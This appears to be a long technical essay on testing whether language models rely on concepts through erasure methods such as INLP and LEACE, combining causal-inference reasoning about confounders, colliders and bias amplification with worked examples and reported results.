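Economists have had to decide what to hold fixed for much longer. *Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter of Angrist and Pischke's (2009) econometrics textbook, estimates how men's wages rise with schooling. The coefficient on a year of schooling is 0.132 (in the logarithm of wages) with nothing held fixed. It falls to 0.114 with age, parents' education, race and region held fixed, and to 0.087 when a military aptitude test score is also held fixed. It falls because these controls reduce the omitted variable bias from advantages that raise both schooling and wages.

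Adding occupation lowers the coefficient again, to 0.066. Angrist and Pischke advise against this step because education affects which jobs people get. Occupation is a *bad control*, a variable that makes a causal estimate worse when held fixed. Even if a lottery decided who went to college, comparing white-collar workers with and without degrees would not be fair, since people who get such jobs without a degree are probably unusually able. The 0.066 therefore mixes this difference in ability with the part of schooling's effect that occupation does not explain.

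Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, turn such advice into a rule based on diagrams of what causes what. Control variables for estimating a total effect must block every non-causal connection between cause and outcome, leave the causal routes open, and create no new connections. The paper is about regression, so the erasure counterparts below are derived here from the running example.

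When the word is visible, its length is a good control variable. Length does not cause a word to be a determiner, but Cinelli and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. It is enough that the word's identity determines both its class and its length, and affects the output through length. Among words of equal length, the output no longer varies with z, and the false positive disappears.

*CausaLM* (2020) built this idea into an eraser. In its main example, a classifier judges whether a political commentary is positive, and the researcher asks how much adjectives affect that judgment. Commentators may choose different adjectives for different politicians, so politician and adjectives are correlated. The method trains BERT further so that it loses information about adjectives (the "treated concept") but keeps information about the politician (the "control concept"). The researcher picks the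 control concept from a diagram of how she thinks the text was produced. *CausaLM* argues that the kind of eraser Elazar and colleagues used is prone to overestimate effects because it has no control concepts. But because the two concepts are correlated, *CausaLM*'s aim of removing one conflicts with its aim of keeping the other.

When the word is hidden, holding w fixed would be a mistake if the claim is about the total effect. Suppose a researcher selects gaps so that the network's length estimate w is uncorrelated with z, believing that this removes a confounder. Because w = 0.6z + 0.8u, u must fall by 0.75 on average for every unit increase in z among the selected gaps. An eraser fitted to the early layer then subtracts z from the first number and adds 0.75z to the second. In the later layer, the first change subtracts 0.6z and the second adds it back, so the output does not change and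 the researcher wrongly concludes that the network ignores z.

If the claim is about the direct effect, w is the right variable to hold fixed, but regression may not be a safe way to do it. Cinelli and colleagues consider a case in which something unobserved affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose some feature of the context raises both w and the output by 0.5 per unit, and z affects only w, by 0.6. Regressing the output on z and w then gives z a coefficient of about −0.23, although its direct effect is zero, because a gap with a high z and an ordinary w probably has a low value of the unobserved feature. In a network, a researcher can avoid this by changing z at the early layer and writing the original w back into the later one. This holds w fixed without selecting certain gaps, so the unobserved feature stays as it was.

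Angrist and Pischke also describe a control variable that is partly good and partly bad. Someone who lacks data on early ability might use scores from a test taken after leaving school, which schooling has raised. A comparable mistake in an erasure experiment would be to measure word length with a probe at a late layer instead of counting letters. If the late measure equals w + 0.3z and the readout uses only w, holding the late measure fixed gives z a coefficient of −0.3. With nothing held fixed, the coefficient is 0.6, so the true value of zero lies between the two. Angrist and Pischke point out that the true effect of schooling can also lie between the two estimates, in which case an imperfect control variable still provides a bound.

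They conclude that variables determined before the cause of interest are generally safe to hold fixed. Economists often don't know which variables were determined first. Interpretability researchers know the order of a model's layers, but they can't use it to order two concepts that appear in the same layer.

### Testing only on correct answers

Items that the model answered correctly show a capability that could be lost, but running an erasure test only on these items may introduce a spurious correlation. Correctness may be a *collider*, a common effect of two variables, and selecting on a common effect can make its causes correlated even when they are otherwise unrelated.

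Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from epidemiology. Infants of smokers die more often than infants of non-smokers, but among infants with low birth weight the relationship reverses. Smoking, malnutrition and birth defects all lower birth weight. A low-weight infant whose mother did not smoke is therefore more likely to have one of the other problems, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

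Suppose a model fills gaps in text and guesses "the" whenever the context contains no useful clue. It is right whenever there is a clue, and also when there is no clue but the missing word is "the". Let z be 1 when the missing word is "the" and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 when there is a clue and 0 otherwise. Suppose z and c are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the hidden state contains both. We study the model's confidence, which depends only on c. Over all gaps, erasing z leaves confidence unchanged.

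Among the correct answers, three equally common combinations remain: z without a clue, a clue without z, and both. So every gap without z now has a clue, but only half of the gaps with z do. An eraser fitted to these items gives c a slope of −0.5 on z. Erasing z therefore produces a mean squared change in the model's confidence equal to a quarter of that confidence's variance, although the model never used z to compute it.

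In this case, the researcher can solve the problem by fitting the eraser to all items, even if she reports results for correct answers separately. The variable she selects on also matters. Cinelli and colleagues note that selecting on an effect of the outcome alone distorts the size of a causal effect but still permits a test of whether it is zero. If confidence is unrelated to z, choosing gaps by confidence cannot create a relation. This exception does not cover correctness, which depends on the right answer as well as on the model.

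### Variables that predict the concept but not the behavior

A variable that comes before z is not always safe to hold fixed. If it predicts z well and is connected with the output only through z, holding it fixed makes any existing bias worse. Economists call such a variable an *instrument* and have methods that use it.

Newspaper headlines omit many determiners, so a variable i that marks whether a word comes from a headline helps predict z. Headlines also favor other short words, so suppose i is unrelated to word length overall. A careful researcher might hold the kind of text fixed by fitting the eraser separately to headlines and ordinary sentences. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose i explains half the variance of z.

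When the word is visible and the readout uses only w, regressing the output on z gives a slope of 0.6, all of it bias. Within each kind of text, the covariance between w and z is still 0.6 because i is unrelated to w, but the variance of z falls to 0.5. The slope is therefore 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the bias doubles. The mean squared change after erasure also doubles, from 0.36 to 1.2² × 0.5 = 0.72.

Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives the general rule for linear models. Holding such a variable fixed multiplies the existing bias by

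$$\frac{1}{1 - R^2},$$

where R² is the share of the cause's variance that the variable explains. At 90 percent, the bias is ten times as large. Once i is fixed, the remaining differences in z have to come from elsewhere, and a larger share of them comes from whatever causes the bias. If there is no bias to begin with, there is nothing to multiply. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) extends the result to many nonlinear models, but also gives exceptions.

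Few variables are completely unrelated to behavior, so Pearl asks when one that affects the outcome directly is worth holding fixed. When the biases point the same way, as they do here, holding i fixed reduces the total bias only if i affects the output at least 1.2 times as strongly as it affects z. The best predictors of z are therefore the riskiest variables to hold fixed, which is inconvenient for interpretability because probes make such predictors easy to find. Pearl recommends ranking candidates instead by their importance to the outcome, here the model's output.

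The data may not be enough to tell which kind of variable i is. Pearl notes that if the source of the bias is unobserved and the cause is continuous, a model in which i is an instrument fits the same data as well as one in which it is a confounder.

### Changing the text to see what follows

Angrist and Pischke say that to measure what college does for someone's earnings, we would have to go back in time and change whether that person went. An interpretability researcher can run the network again. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes the same point about explaining a model's predictions. The predictor is itself the causal system, so a researcher can compare its output on a text with its output on an altered version.

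This lets one measure m, the part of the correlation that the network creates. When the word is visible, one can replace "the" with "cat", which changes the class but not the number of letters, and check whether the later layer's representation of length changes. If it stays the same across many such pairs, length is not a mediator. When the word is hidden, one can change the surrounding sentence so that the gap needs an adverb instead of a determiner. If the length estimate changes while the other clues stay the same, the network computes part of w from z.

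A probe for w trained on ordinary text may use class as a clue to length, and its reading would then change when only z had changed. Training the probe on words whose class and length are unrelated avoids this.

Writing good pairs is harder for other concepts. *CausaLM* observes that deleting adjectives is easy but changing the politician in a commentary is not, because the politician affects which topics come up. People can often write such pairs by hand, but it takes work. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept, such as the quality of the service. Editing the text also tests something slightly different from erasure. It shows that the output depends on a property of the text, but not which layer's representation carries the effect.

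A researcher can instead edit an early layer and measure w at a later one, but the edit must change z alone, which rules out oracle LEACE. A better starting point is the difference between the hidden states of two texts matched on w. The researcher can then look for other changes by comparing the texts themselves, where properties such as the number of letters can at least be counted.

### Who decides what the variables are

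So far we have taken z and w as given, but in practice someone has to choose them. Causal inference methods are used to work out how a given set of variables affect one another, and they cannot show that the set was the right one. For example, linguists disagree about where one part of speech ends and another begins, and a researcher could measure shortness in letters, syllables or tokens. On this view, a causal claim about a network depends on a subjective choice that mathematics cannot validate.

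The running example shows how much can depend on the choice. With the word visible, the output is y = w, and the readout gives z no weight. Now replace w with w* = w − 0.6z, which measures how short a word is for its class. The same output becomes

$$y = 0.6z + w^*.$$

The network has not changed, but in these variables the readout gives z a weight of 0.6, and the erasure result that looked like a false positive is correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat it as a general fact about causal models that one system can be divided into different sets of variables, depending on which interventions count as basic.

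Causal claims would be empty if researchers could choose variables however they liked. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that every network matches every algorithm if hidden states can be translated into variables by any reversible function. In its experiments, nonlinear translations made even networks with random weights behave like the intended algorithm under more than 80 percent of interventions.

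Restricting the translation to linear functions rules out that extreme case, but not every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. They then take a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls number. Copying a sentence's value along that halfway direction from "the woman" to "the man" changes both the gender and number coordinates. The change in the number coordinate can turn "is" into "are", so the model appears to use gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues found false features of this kind in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

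The best reply is that choosing variables takes judgment, but this doesn't make the answers subjective. Consider replacing a noun with a determiner of the same length. In terms of z and w, the output stays the same because w does. In terms of z and w*, z rises by 1 and w* falls by 0.6, so the output again stays the same. Both descriptions give the same result for every fully specified edit. They differ on whether the readout "uses" z because one holds the word's length fixed when z changes, while the other holds fixed its length relative to its class. Once a claim specifies which of these is held fixed, it has a definite answer.

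Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that what a researcher can identify depends on the interactions available to her, just as a magnetized and an unmagnetized iron filing look alike until someone brings a magnet. If sentiment and topic always change together in her texts, she cannot separate them and should claim only what is true of both. She need not assume that the network has one true set of variables. Geiger and colleagues add that she can choose between sets by how well each generalizes and predicts. If w* is a word's length relative to the average for its class in the text at hand, the weight on z is 0 when class and length are unrelated in the text and 0.9 when their correlation is 0.9. With z and w, the weights are 0 and 1 on every text, which is a good reason to prefer that pair.

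This reply doesn't help when the labels fail to capture the intended concept. If annotators mark "that" as a determiner in some sentences and a pronoun in others without a clear rule, even a precisely specified edit changes something ill-defined. People have to check for this by reading a sample of the labeled words and altered texts, and others can repeat the check only if the researcher publishes the labeling rules with the code.

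## Remove the concept completely, and read an unchanged result

After settling on a claim, a layer and a kind of text, a researcher has to choose an eraser. Erasers for the same concept differ in how much of it they leave behind and how much other information they damage, and studies of part of speech in BERT have reached different conclusions depending on the eraser they used. Leftover traces matter mainly when behavior stays the same, because they are one of several reasons the model might still rely on the concept despite that result.

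### Four ways to delete directions

Elazar and colleagues erase concepts with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear probe, deletes the direction of its weights, and repeats. When a concept has several classes, each round deletes one direction per class. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues point out that twenty rounds for 41 grammatical relations can mean up to 820 deletions, more than BERT's 768 dimensions.

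The running example, with h = (z, w) and a correlation of 0.6, shows why INLP deletes so much. A least-squares probe predicts z perfectly from the first number, so the first round sets that number to zero. The next probe can still predict z from w, so the second round deletes w too, leaving nothing. INLP deletes too much here because it removes the direction that best predicts z, (1, 0), rather than the direction along which the states shift with z, (1, 0.6).

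For a concept with two classes, *mean projection* computes the average hidden state of each class and deletes the direction that connects the two averages. With more classes, it deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of all other words.

*Spectral attribute removal* (SAL) computes the covariances between the labels and the numbers in the hidden state, then deletes the directions in which these are largest. The user chooses how many directions to delete. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that SAL removes the concept completely for linear probes if it deletes every direction with any covariance. They also showed that SAL is the same as mean projection when there are two classes.

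*Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure* (RLACE) trains an eraser and a probe against each other. The eraser deletes a fixed number of directions, chosen to maximize the probe's errors, while the probe is trained to minimize them. In the running example, (1, 0.6) is the only single direction whose deletion prevents every linear probe from recovering the concept, so a successful run of RLACE ends with the same edit as mean projection and SAL.

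### When no linear probe can succeed

Belrose and colleagues also proved that linear removal is complete, meaning no linear probe does better than a constant guess, exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state.

Half of the proof shows that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess when the classes have equal average states. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average state. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. A probe therefore does no better on the real states than it would if each word's state were replaced by its class's average. When those averages are equal, the replacement gives every word the same state, and the probe can only make a constant guess.

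Conversely, if some class has a different average from the rest, a linear probe can beat the best constant guess. Adding a small weight on the direction of that difference to the constant guess lowers the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize.

The theorem is about losses and may not hold for accuracy. Suppose that determiners and other words are equally common, and that one number in the edited state is 1 for 90 percent of determiners and −9 for the rest. For other words, it is −1 in 90 percent of cases and 9 in the rest. The average is zero for both groups, so a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. Yet the rule "positive means determiner" is right 90 percent of the time, and a later layer with a threshold at zero could apply it.

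### LEACE

Any linear eraser that makes the class averages equal must set the directions in which they differ to zero. It is free to choose what happens to the rest of the state. The methods above use an *orthogonal projection*, which leaves everything at right angles to the deleted directions as it was. LEACE instead makes the edit as small as possible, using the formula

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]).$$

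It works in three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract the average state and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of h. Every direction now has variance 1, and no two directions are correlated.
2. Project. Use P to pick out the part of the whitened state that lies in the directions that covary with the labels.
3. Unwhiten. Convert that part back to the original units with W⁺, and subtract it from h.

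In the running example, z is one of the numbers in h, so LEACE makes the same edit as oracle LEACE. The table shows the results of applying each method to the example. The last column gives the mean squared change in the output of the readout that uses only w.

| Eraser | Edited state | Variance of z a linear probe still explains | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0, w) | 36% | 0 |
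| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean projection, SAL or RLACE | (−0.44r, 0.74r), with r = w − 0.6z | 0 | 0.405 |
| LEACE | (0, r) | 0 | 0.36 |

This readout gives z no weight, so erasing the concept should have no effect on performance. The measured effect is zero after one round of INLP, but that round doesn't erase the concept. After a second round, the measurement shows a total loss of performance.

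LEACE and the orthogonal projection both remove 0.6z from w, which accounts for 0.36. The orthogonal projection also shrinks the remainder r by about a quarter, which adds another 0.045 because a frozen readout was fitted to r at its original scale. Both edits keep only r, so the orthogonal projection destroys no more information than LEACE, and a refitted linear readout would perform equally well on either.

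The same reasoning extends to real hidden states. SAL with all its directions and LEACE set the same directions to zero, so each edited state can be computed from the other, but they differ in where they put what remains. LEACE's edit, like oracle LEACE's, is the smallest for every weighting of the numbers in h, even one that counts only a single direction. Therefore, no other linear eraser that fully removes z changes the output of a frozen linear readout less, which is a good reason to use LEACE by default.

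Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and RLACE on a task where a probe predicts a person's gender from BERT's representation of their short biography. Only LEACE reduced the probe's accuracy to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long.

### One concept, different verdicts

Belrose and colleagues also repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing 18 tags at one layer at a time and letting the later layers run as usual. With INLP, word prediction got worse most when they edited layer 6. With LEACE, it hardly got worse until layer 8, and the largest drop was at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly predictable, whereas LEACE removed 17. Their random baseline deleted 18 directions, which makes it a fair comparison for LEACE but doesn't show how much harm deleting 360 directions does by itself.

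They concluded that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Another explanation is that later layers undo an early erasure. After an edit at layer 3, the model has nine more layers to recover the part of speech from neighboring words, but after an edit at layer 11 it has only one. The experiment can't distinguish between a concept that the model uses late and one that it restores whenever enough layers remain.

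Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared erasers at BERT's last layer, so no later layers could affect the result. Their results for coarse part of speech appeared earlier, and the table gives those for two finer concepts next to Elazar and colleagues' original results. Each pair of figures shows the percentage of words the model predicted correctly, first after erasing the concept and then after deleting the same number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94.12%.

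| Eraser | Directions removed (relation, fine part of speech) | Grammatical relation: erased / random | Fine part of speech: erased / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 738, 585 | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 |
| INLP, repeated | 779, 765 | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 |
| Mean projection | 41, 45 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 |
| LEACE | 41, 45 | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 |

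INLP gave opposite results for fine-grained part of speech in two studies. In the original study, erasing the concept did far more harm than random deletion, which suggested that BERT relies on it. When the experiment was repeated, random deletion did more harm, so the result no longer supported that conclusion. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in INLP's probe training, which changes how many rounds it needs. Neither comparison means much, though, once an eraser has deleted three quarters of the state.

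Erasing either concept lowers accuracy with both mean projection and LEACE, while deleting a few dozen random directions doesn't. Mean projection lowered accuracy more than LEACE for all three concepts, whether the word was visible or hidden, as the running example would lead one to expect of an orthogonal projection.

As a further check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the true labels back to the edited states and trained a new readout. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87 percent after INLP. INLP had therefore removed at least some information that the labels could not replace. These figures come from single runs, though the researchers report similar results for the runs they repeated. They recommend starting with mean projection because it takes less computation, but warn that a few extreme states can distort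 its averages. For hidden states of ordinary size, LEACE takes so little computation that this difference rarely decides the choice.

### Erasing at every layer

Later layers can restore a concept that was erased earlier, which is one reason to erase it at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this *concept scrubbing*. They fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, pass the edited states to the next layer, and fit the next eraser on the resulting states. Erasers that were all fitted on the unedited model could fail when applied together, because each edit changes the states that later erasers receive.

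"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" describes an experiment that erased part of speech from seven language models and measured the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. For LLaMA 30B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 with the erasure method LEACE and to 3.16 with another method, SAL. Erasing random directions left it at 0.62. The paper takes the gap between the two methods as a sign that SAL does more damage to other features, and notes that using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate of the effect of part of speech.

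A model that predicts tokens only from how common they are would need 2.90 bits per byte on the same text. Scrubbing with SAL made all three LLaMA models worse than that. On the data for Pythia, another family of models, this baseline is 2.66, and scrubbing with LEACE left three of the four models above it, including the largest (3.20). A model that lacked only part of speech should still be able to use token frequency. Losses this high therefore suggest that the model has broken down more generally, so they can't measure how much it relies on part of speech.

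Two details of the procedure also affect how to read these numbers. LEACE isn't an orthogonal projection, so it can lengthen vectors, and at some layers it made the hidden states grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. The text also had no human annotations, so the part-of-speech tags came from an automatic tagger, which makes mistakes.

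### Traces that linear probes miss

Whether linear erasure is enough depends on how the model uses the edited state. At the last layer of a language model, where the readout is linear, no word's score can differ on average between classes after LEACE. After an edit at a middle layer, later layers can also use differences that don't affect the averages. Suppose a number in the state is 1 or −1 for determiners and 3 or −3 for other words, with both signs equally common. Both averages are zero, but squaring the number gives 1 for every determiner and 9 for every other word.

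Networks can learn to make a concept linearly readable again after LEACE erases it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied LEACE to image backgrounds at layer 9 of a vision model, DINOv2, and left all the model's weights free to train. At that layer, linear probes scored 0.44 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, the linear probes' scores had recovered too. The classes had equal averages after erasure but still varied in different directions. The next layer computed products that turned this difference in variation back into a difference in averages. A frozen model can't adapt like this, but it may already contain units that do something similar.

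Informal evidence from a frozen model supports the same conclusion. In a comment on a post by d_model, a company that trains AI agents for research on model internals, a reader describes erasing types of protein structure from the protein model ESM-2. After the reader removed the differences between class averages, a further edit that targeted the shape of each class still lowered the probability of the correct amino acid by 2 percent.

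Several methods try to remove nonlinear traces as well. An early approach computes many nonlinear functions of the hidden state and applies a linear eraser to them. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this defeats only probes that are linear in the chosen functions. When they tested earlier nonlinear erasers with a range of probes, even the best eraser left gender or race predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the edited state and the concept are independent.

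Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that would make the whole distribution of states the same for each class. On BERT's original representations of biographies, a nonlinear probe identified gender with 99.4 percent accuracy, and another classifier identified profession with 80.0 percent accuracy. When the projection kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, accuracy fell to 55.9 percent for gender, close to the 53.5 percent for guessing, and to 65.5 percent for profession. When it kept only 50, both fell to 54.1 percent. Both projections delete more than 600 dimensions, which raises the same problem as INLP when testing whether a model relies on a concept.

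*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that loses less of the other information in the hidden state. It trains one network to compress the hidden state into a code, and another to rebuild the state from the code and the concept label. Because the label supplies the concept, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any dependence between the code and the label. On the same biographies, profession could still be predicted with about 74 percent accuracy when gender prediction was near chance, compared with 56 to 61 percent for Obliviator.

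However, a frozen model can't take this code as input, because it isn't a hidden state. A researcher can rebuild a hidden state by supplying a label, but that gives the word a different value of the concept instead of removing the concept. Nonlinear erasers that work well for fairness, where someone trains a new classifier on the output, may therefore be useless for amnesic probing.

Simai and colleagues prove that their method is optimal if the code is exactly independent of the concept and the reconstruction is perfect. They also assume that the concept is independent of everything else in the hidden state, which rules out correlated concepts such as w. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a limit that doesn't need that assumption, for cases where there are finitely many possible states and no state occurs in more than one class. After perfect erasure, the edited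 state can carry at most the information that h contains once the concept is known. For example, if z and w are each 0 or 1, equally often, with a correlation of 0.6, then w carries one bit on its own but only 0.72 bits once z is known, so a perfect eraser loses at least 0.28 bits of w.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe from detecting a concept without destroying much other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in encrypted form. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested an eraser called QLEACE, which also removes quadratic information, such as differences in spread. QLEACE usually made a concept harder for new networks to learn than LEACE did, but one type of image network learned it more easily after QLEACE than after any other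 erasure. d_model reports in its post that AI agents have since designed erasers that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with edits just as small, so practical methods may still improve.

A sensible way to test whether a model relies on a concept is to erase the concept with LEACE and then train a nonlinear probe on the edited states. If the probe can't recover the concept, unchanged behavior is stronger evidence that the model doesn't rely on it. If the probe can, the result covers only the linear part of the concept, and the researcher should say so.

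### When the labels are wrong

A researcher erases the concept as labeled, which may differ from the concept as the model represents it. The *reliability* of the labels, λ, is the share of their variance that comes from the concept. The effects of imperfect reliability depend on the kind of error and on the eraser, and can be derived from the regression formulas.

Let the labels be z + e, where e is random error with a variance of 0.25. Since z has variance 1, λ is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.8 times the label from the first number in the hidden state, leaving

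$$z - 0.8(z + e) = 0.2z - 0.8e.$$

The variance of this remainder is 0.2, and a linear probe trained on the true concept could still explain a fifth of the variance of z. A probe trained on the noisy labels would explain none of their variance, so the usual check would indicate complete erasure.

LEACE without the oracle avoids this problem if the errors are random. It uses the labels only to find the directions in which h varies with z, and random errors don't change those directions given enough data. The same holds for mean projection and SAL.

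But labeling errors are often systematic. An automatic tagger might label a word as a determiner partly because it is short. If the error depends on how short a word is for its class, and the hidden state encodes this, then LEACE erases a mixture of class and shortness. With the same reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variance of z again remains. The taggers used for concept scrubbing probably make such errors, since they use the same context as the language model.

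A modest amount of error alone is unlikely to hide strong reliance. If the readout uses only z, the mean squared change in output falls from 1.00 to 0.80. Error is more likely to hide reliance when later layers are nonlinear, because a threshold may work almost as well on a weak signal as on a strong one. The researcher can check by having people carefully label a sample and training a probe for those labels on the edited states.

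### Copies elsewhere in the network

A language model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, and several of these states may carry the same concept. Erasing the concept from one state leaves it in the others. For example, after plurality is erased from a noun's state, the model may still recover it from the word "these" before the noun.

The edited state can even help recover the concept. In the running example, LEACE leaves r = w − 0.6z, and no linear probe can predict z from r across all words. But among words of the same length, w is constant, so r determines z exactly. If the model can read the word's length from another token, it can subtract r from w to recover z.

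Belrose and colleagues measured how differently a profession classifier treated biographies of women and men in the same profession. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the edited states raised it to 0.158. Although no linear probe could predict gender across all the biographies, enough information about gender remained within professions for the refitted classifier to use. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks for such information by training a separate probe for the concept within each class of the main task.

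Later layers may restore the concept very quickly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after the model's first block of layers. The share of the measure's variance that a linear probe could explain fell from 0.903 to almost zero. Right after the second block's attention step, which moves information between tokens, it was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure. The study cautions that this shows only what a probe can recover. The model may have rebuilt the original representation or formed a different one.

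A researcher who finds no change in behavior should therefore probe for the concept at every later layer. If the concept has returned, the experiment has tested whether the model needs it between the layer where it was erased and the layer where it reappeared, and the researcher can conclude little about the rest of the network.

### Later layers that compensate

Behavior can also survive because other parts of the network compensate for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* showed that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another often compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have made a network robust to missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary training text, but the compensation was incomplete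 and noisy, and it varied from head to head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the units that compensate for a failure were active all along, rather than switching on like a backup when it happens. They gave four language models true and false statements and measured how strongly each model favored the right verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of this preference. They then weakened and reversed the signal in those neurons step by step, and recorded what later units contributed at each step.

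Most contributions changed roughly in a straight line with signal strength, and lines fitted to three strengths predicted the contributions at others. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal became weak enough. Of the 81 later units and directions examined, 52 reliably opposed the main neurons. These *counterweights* already did so in the intact model, so weakening the main neurons' signal also weakened the opposition. The experiment covers one task, one position in the text, and only units whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth, so other kinds of compensation may exist.

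If this account is right, compensation is not always an error in the experiment. Suppose one part of a network adds z to the output, and a later unit subtracts 0.7 times the z it reads. The output is then 0.3z, and erasing z before both parts changes it by a mean square of 0.09. That is the correct total effect, because changing z by one unit changes the output by 0.3. If the claim is about what the first part contributes directly, the researcher has to hold the later unit at its original value during the erasure, and the mean-square change is then 1.00.

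Detecting a true backup requires a different test, because if the network has two copies of a concept and needs just one, its behavior changes only when both are erased. Ahmad and colleagues saw signs of such sharing in models with two main neurons, where weakening both at once sometimes affected later units more than the combined effects of weakening each separately. Concept scrubbing removes all the copies that linear probes can find, but it does more general damage.

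### What makes an unchanged result informative

For these reasons, an unchanged result is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept, unless the researcher can show that the result would have changed if it did. Medical laboratories run a similar check by including a sample known to be positive. None of the erasure studies above reports such a check for its null results, so the following procedure is a proposal based on the examples.

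The simplest version uses a concept that the model clearly uses. Changing "the dog" to "the dogs" in a sentence makes a competent model switch from "is" to "are", so its choice of verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. If erasing grammatical number at some layer leaves the verb unchanged, erasure is not a sensitive test at that layer, and an unchanged result after erasing phrase boundaries there is little evidence that the model doesn't use them.

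A *planted concept* gives more control. The researcher trains a copy of the model so that its output depends on some property to a known degree, and runs the same eraser at the same layer. In the running example, she might add 0.4v to the output, where v is a new property with variance 1 that is unrelated to z and w. Erasing v completely should produce a mean squared change of 0.16 in the output. She then repeats this with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, which should produce changes of 0.04 and 0.01, until the test no longer reliably detects the effect.

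The planted concept has to resemble the one in question. A planted concept that occupies a single direction at one layer will be easier to erase than a concept that the model learned by itself and stores in several places. The planted concept should also have similar correlations with other properties. If it is unrelated to w, it can't reveal the kind of cancellation that hides z in the output 0.6z − w.

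The researcher should also state the smallest effect that her data could have detected. Take a test set the size of the one Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used, with 47,095 tokens in 1,700 sentences, and suppose that erasure changes 2 percent of the predictions from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If these changes are independent, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02}{47{,}095}} \approx 0.00065,$$

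or 0.065 percentage points. A test at the usual 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true change of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 0.18 points here. Predictions within a sentence are not independent, however. In the extreme case where all of a sentence's predictions change together, the smallest detectable change would be about five times as large, or almost a full point. Resampling whole sentences gives a realistic figure between the two.

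An average can also hide a large effect on a few words. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke their results down by part of speech, they found that LEACE had lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and left accuracy on verbs unchanged. In a text with few determiners, the overall change might have looked like noise. But results for small groups are imprecise. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 determiners and 5 conjunctions, which is enough to establish a drop of 68 points but not a drop of 5.

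The phrase-start result of Elazar and colleagues would be easier to defend if it were stated more narrowly than "this part of BERT doesn't use them." The narrower claim would be that removing the phrase-start information that linear probes can recover from the last layer did not lower average accuracy by more than a stated amount, in a test that did detect a planted concept of a stated strength. Elazar and colleagues did not run the planted-concept experiment that this claim requires.

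## Separate the concept from what occurs with it

A planted concept can show that an erasure test would detect reliance on a concept, but not that a change in behavior comes from z. In the running example, erasing z produced a mean squared change of 0.36 in the output of a model that used only w. The short-regression formula implies the same kind of error for any correlated concept the readout uses, and the error also occurs in trained networks. A researcher who has labels for w can avoid it in several ways, but inaccurate labels bring part of it back.

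### Classifiers with no reason to use the concept

Nobody knows whether an ordinary model uses the concept, so it is hard to tell a false positive from a true one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, avoided this problem by training classifiers for which the concept was not useful.

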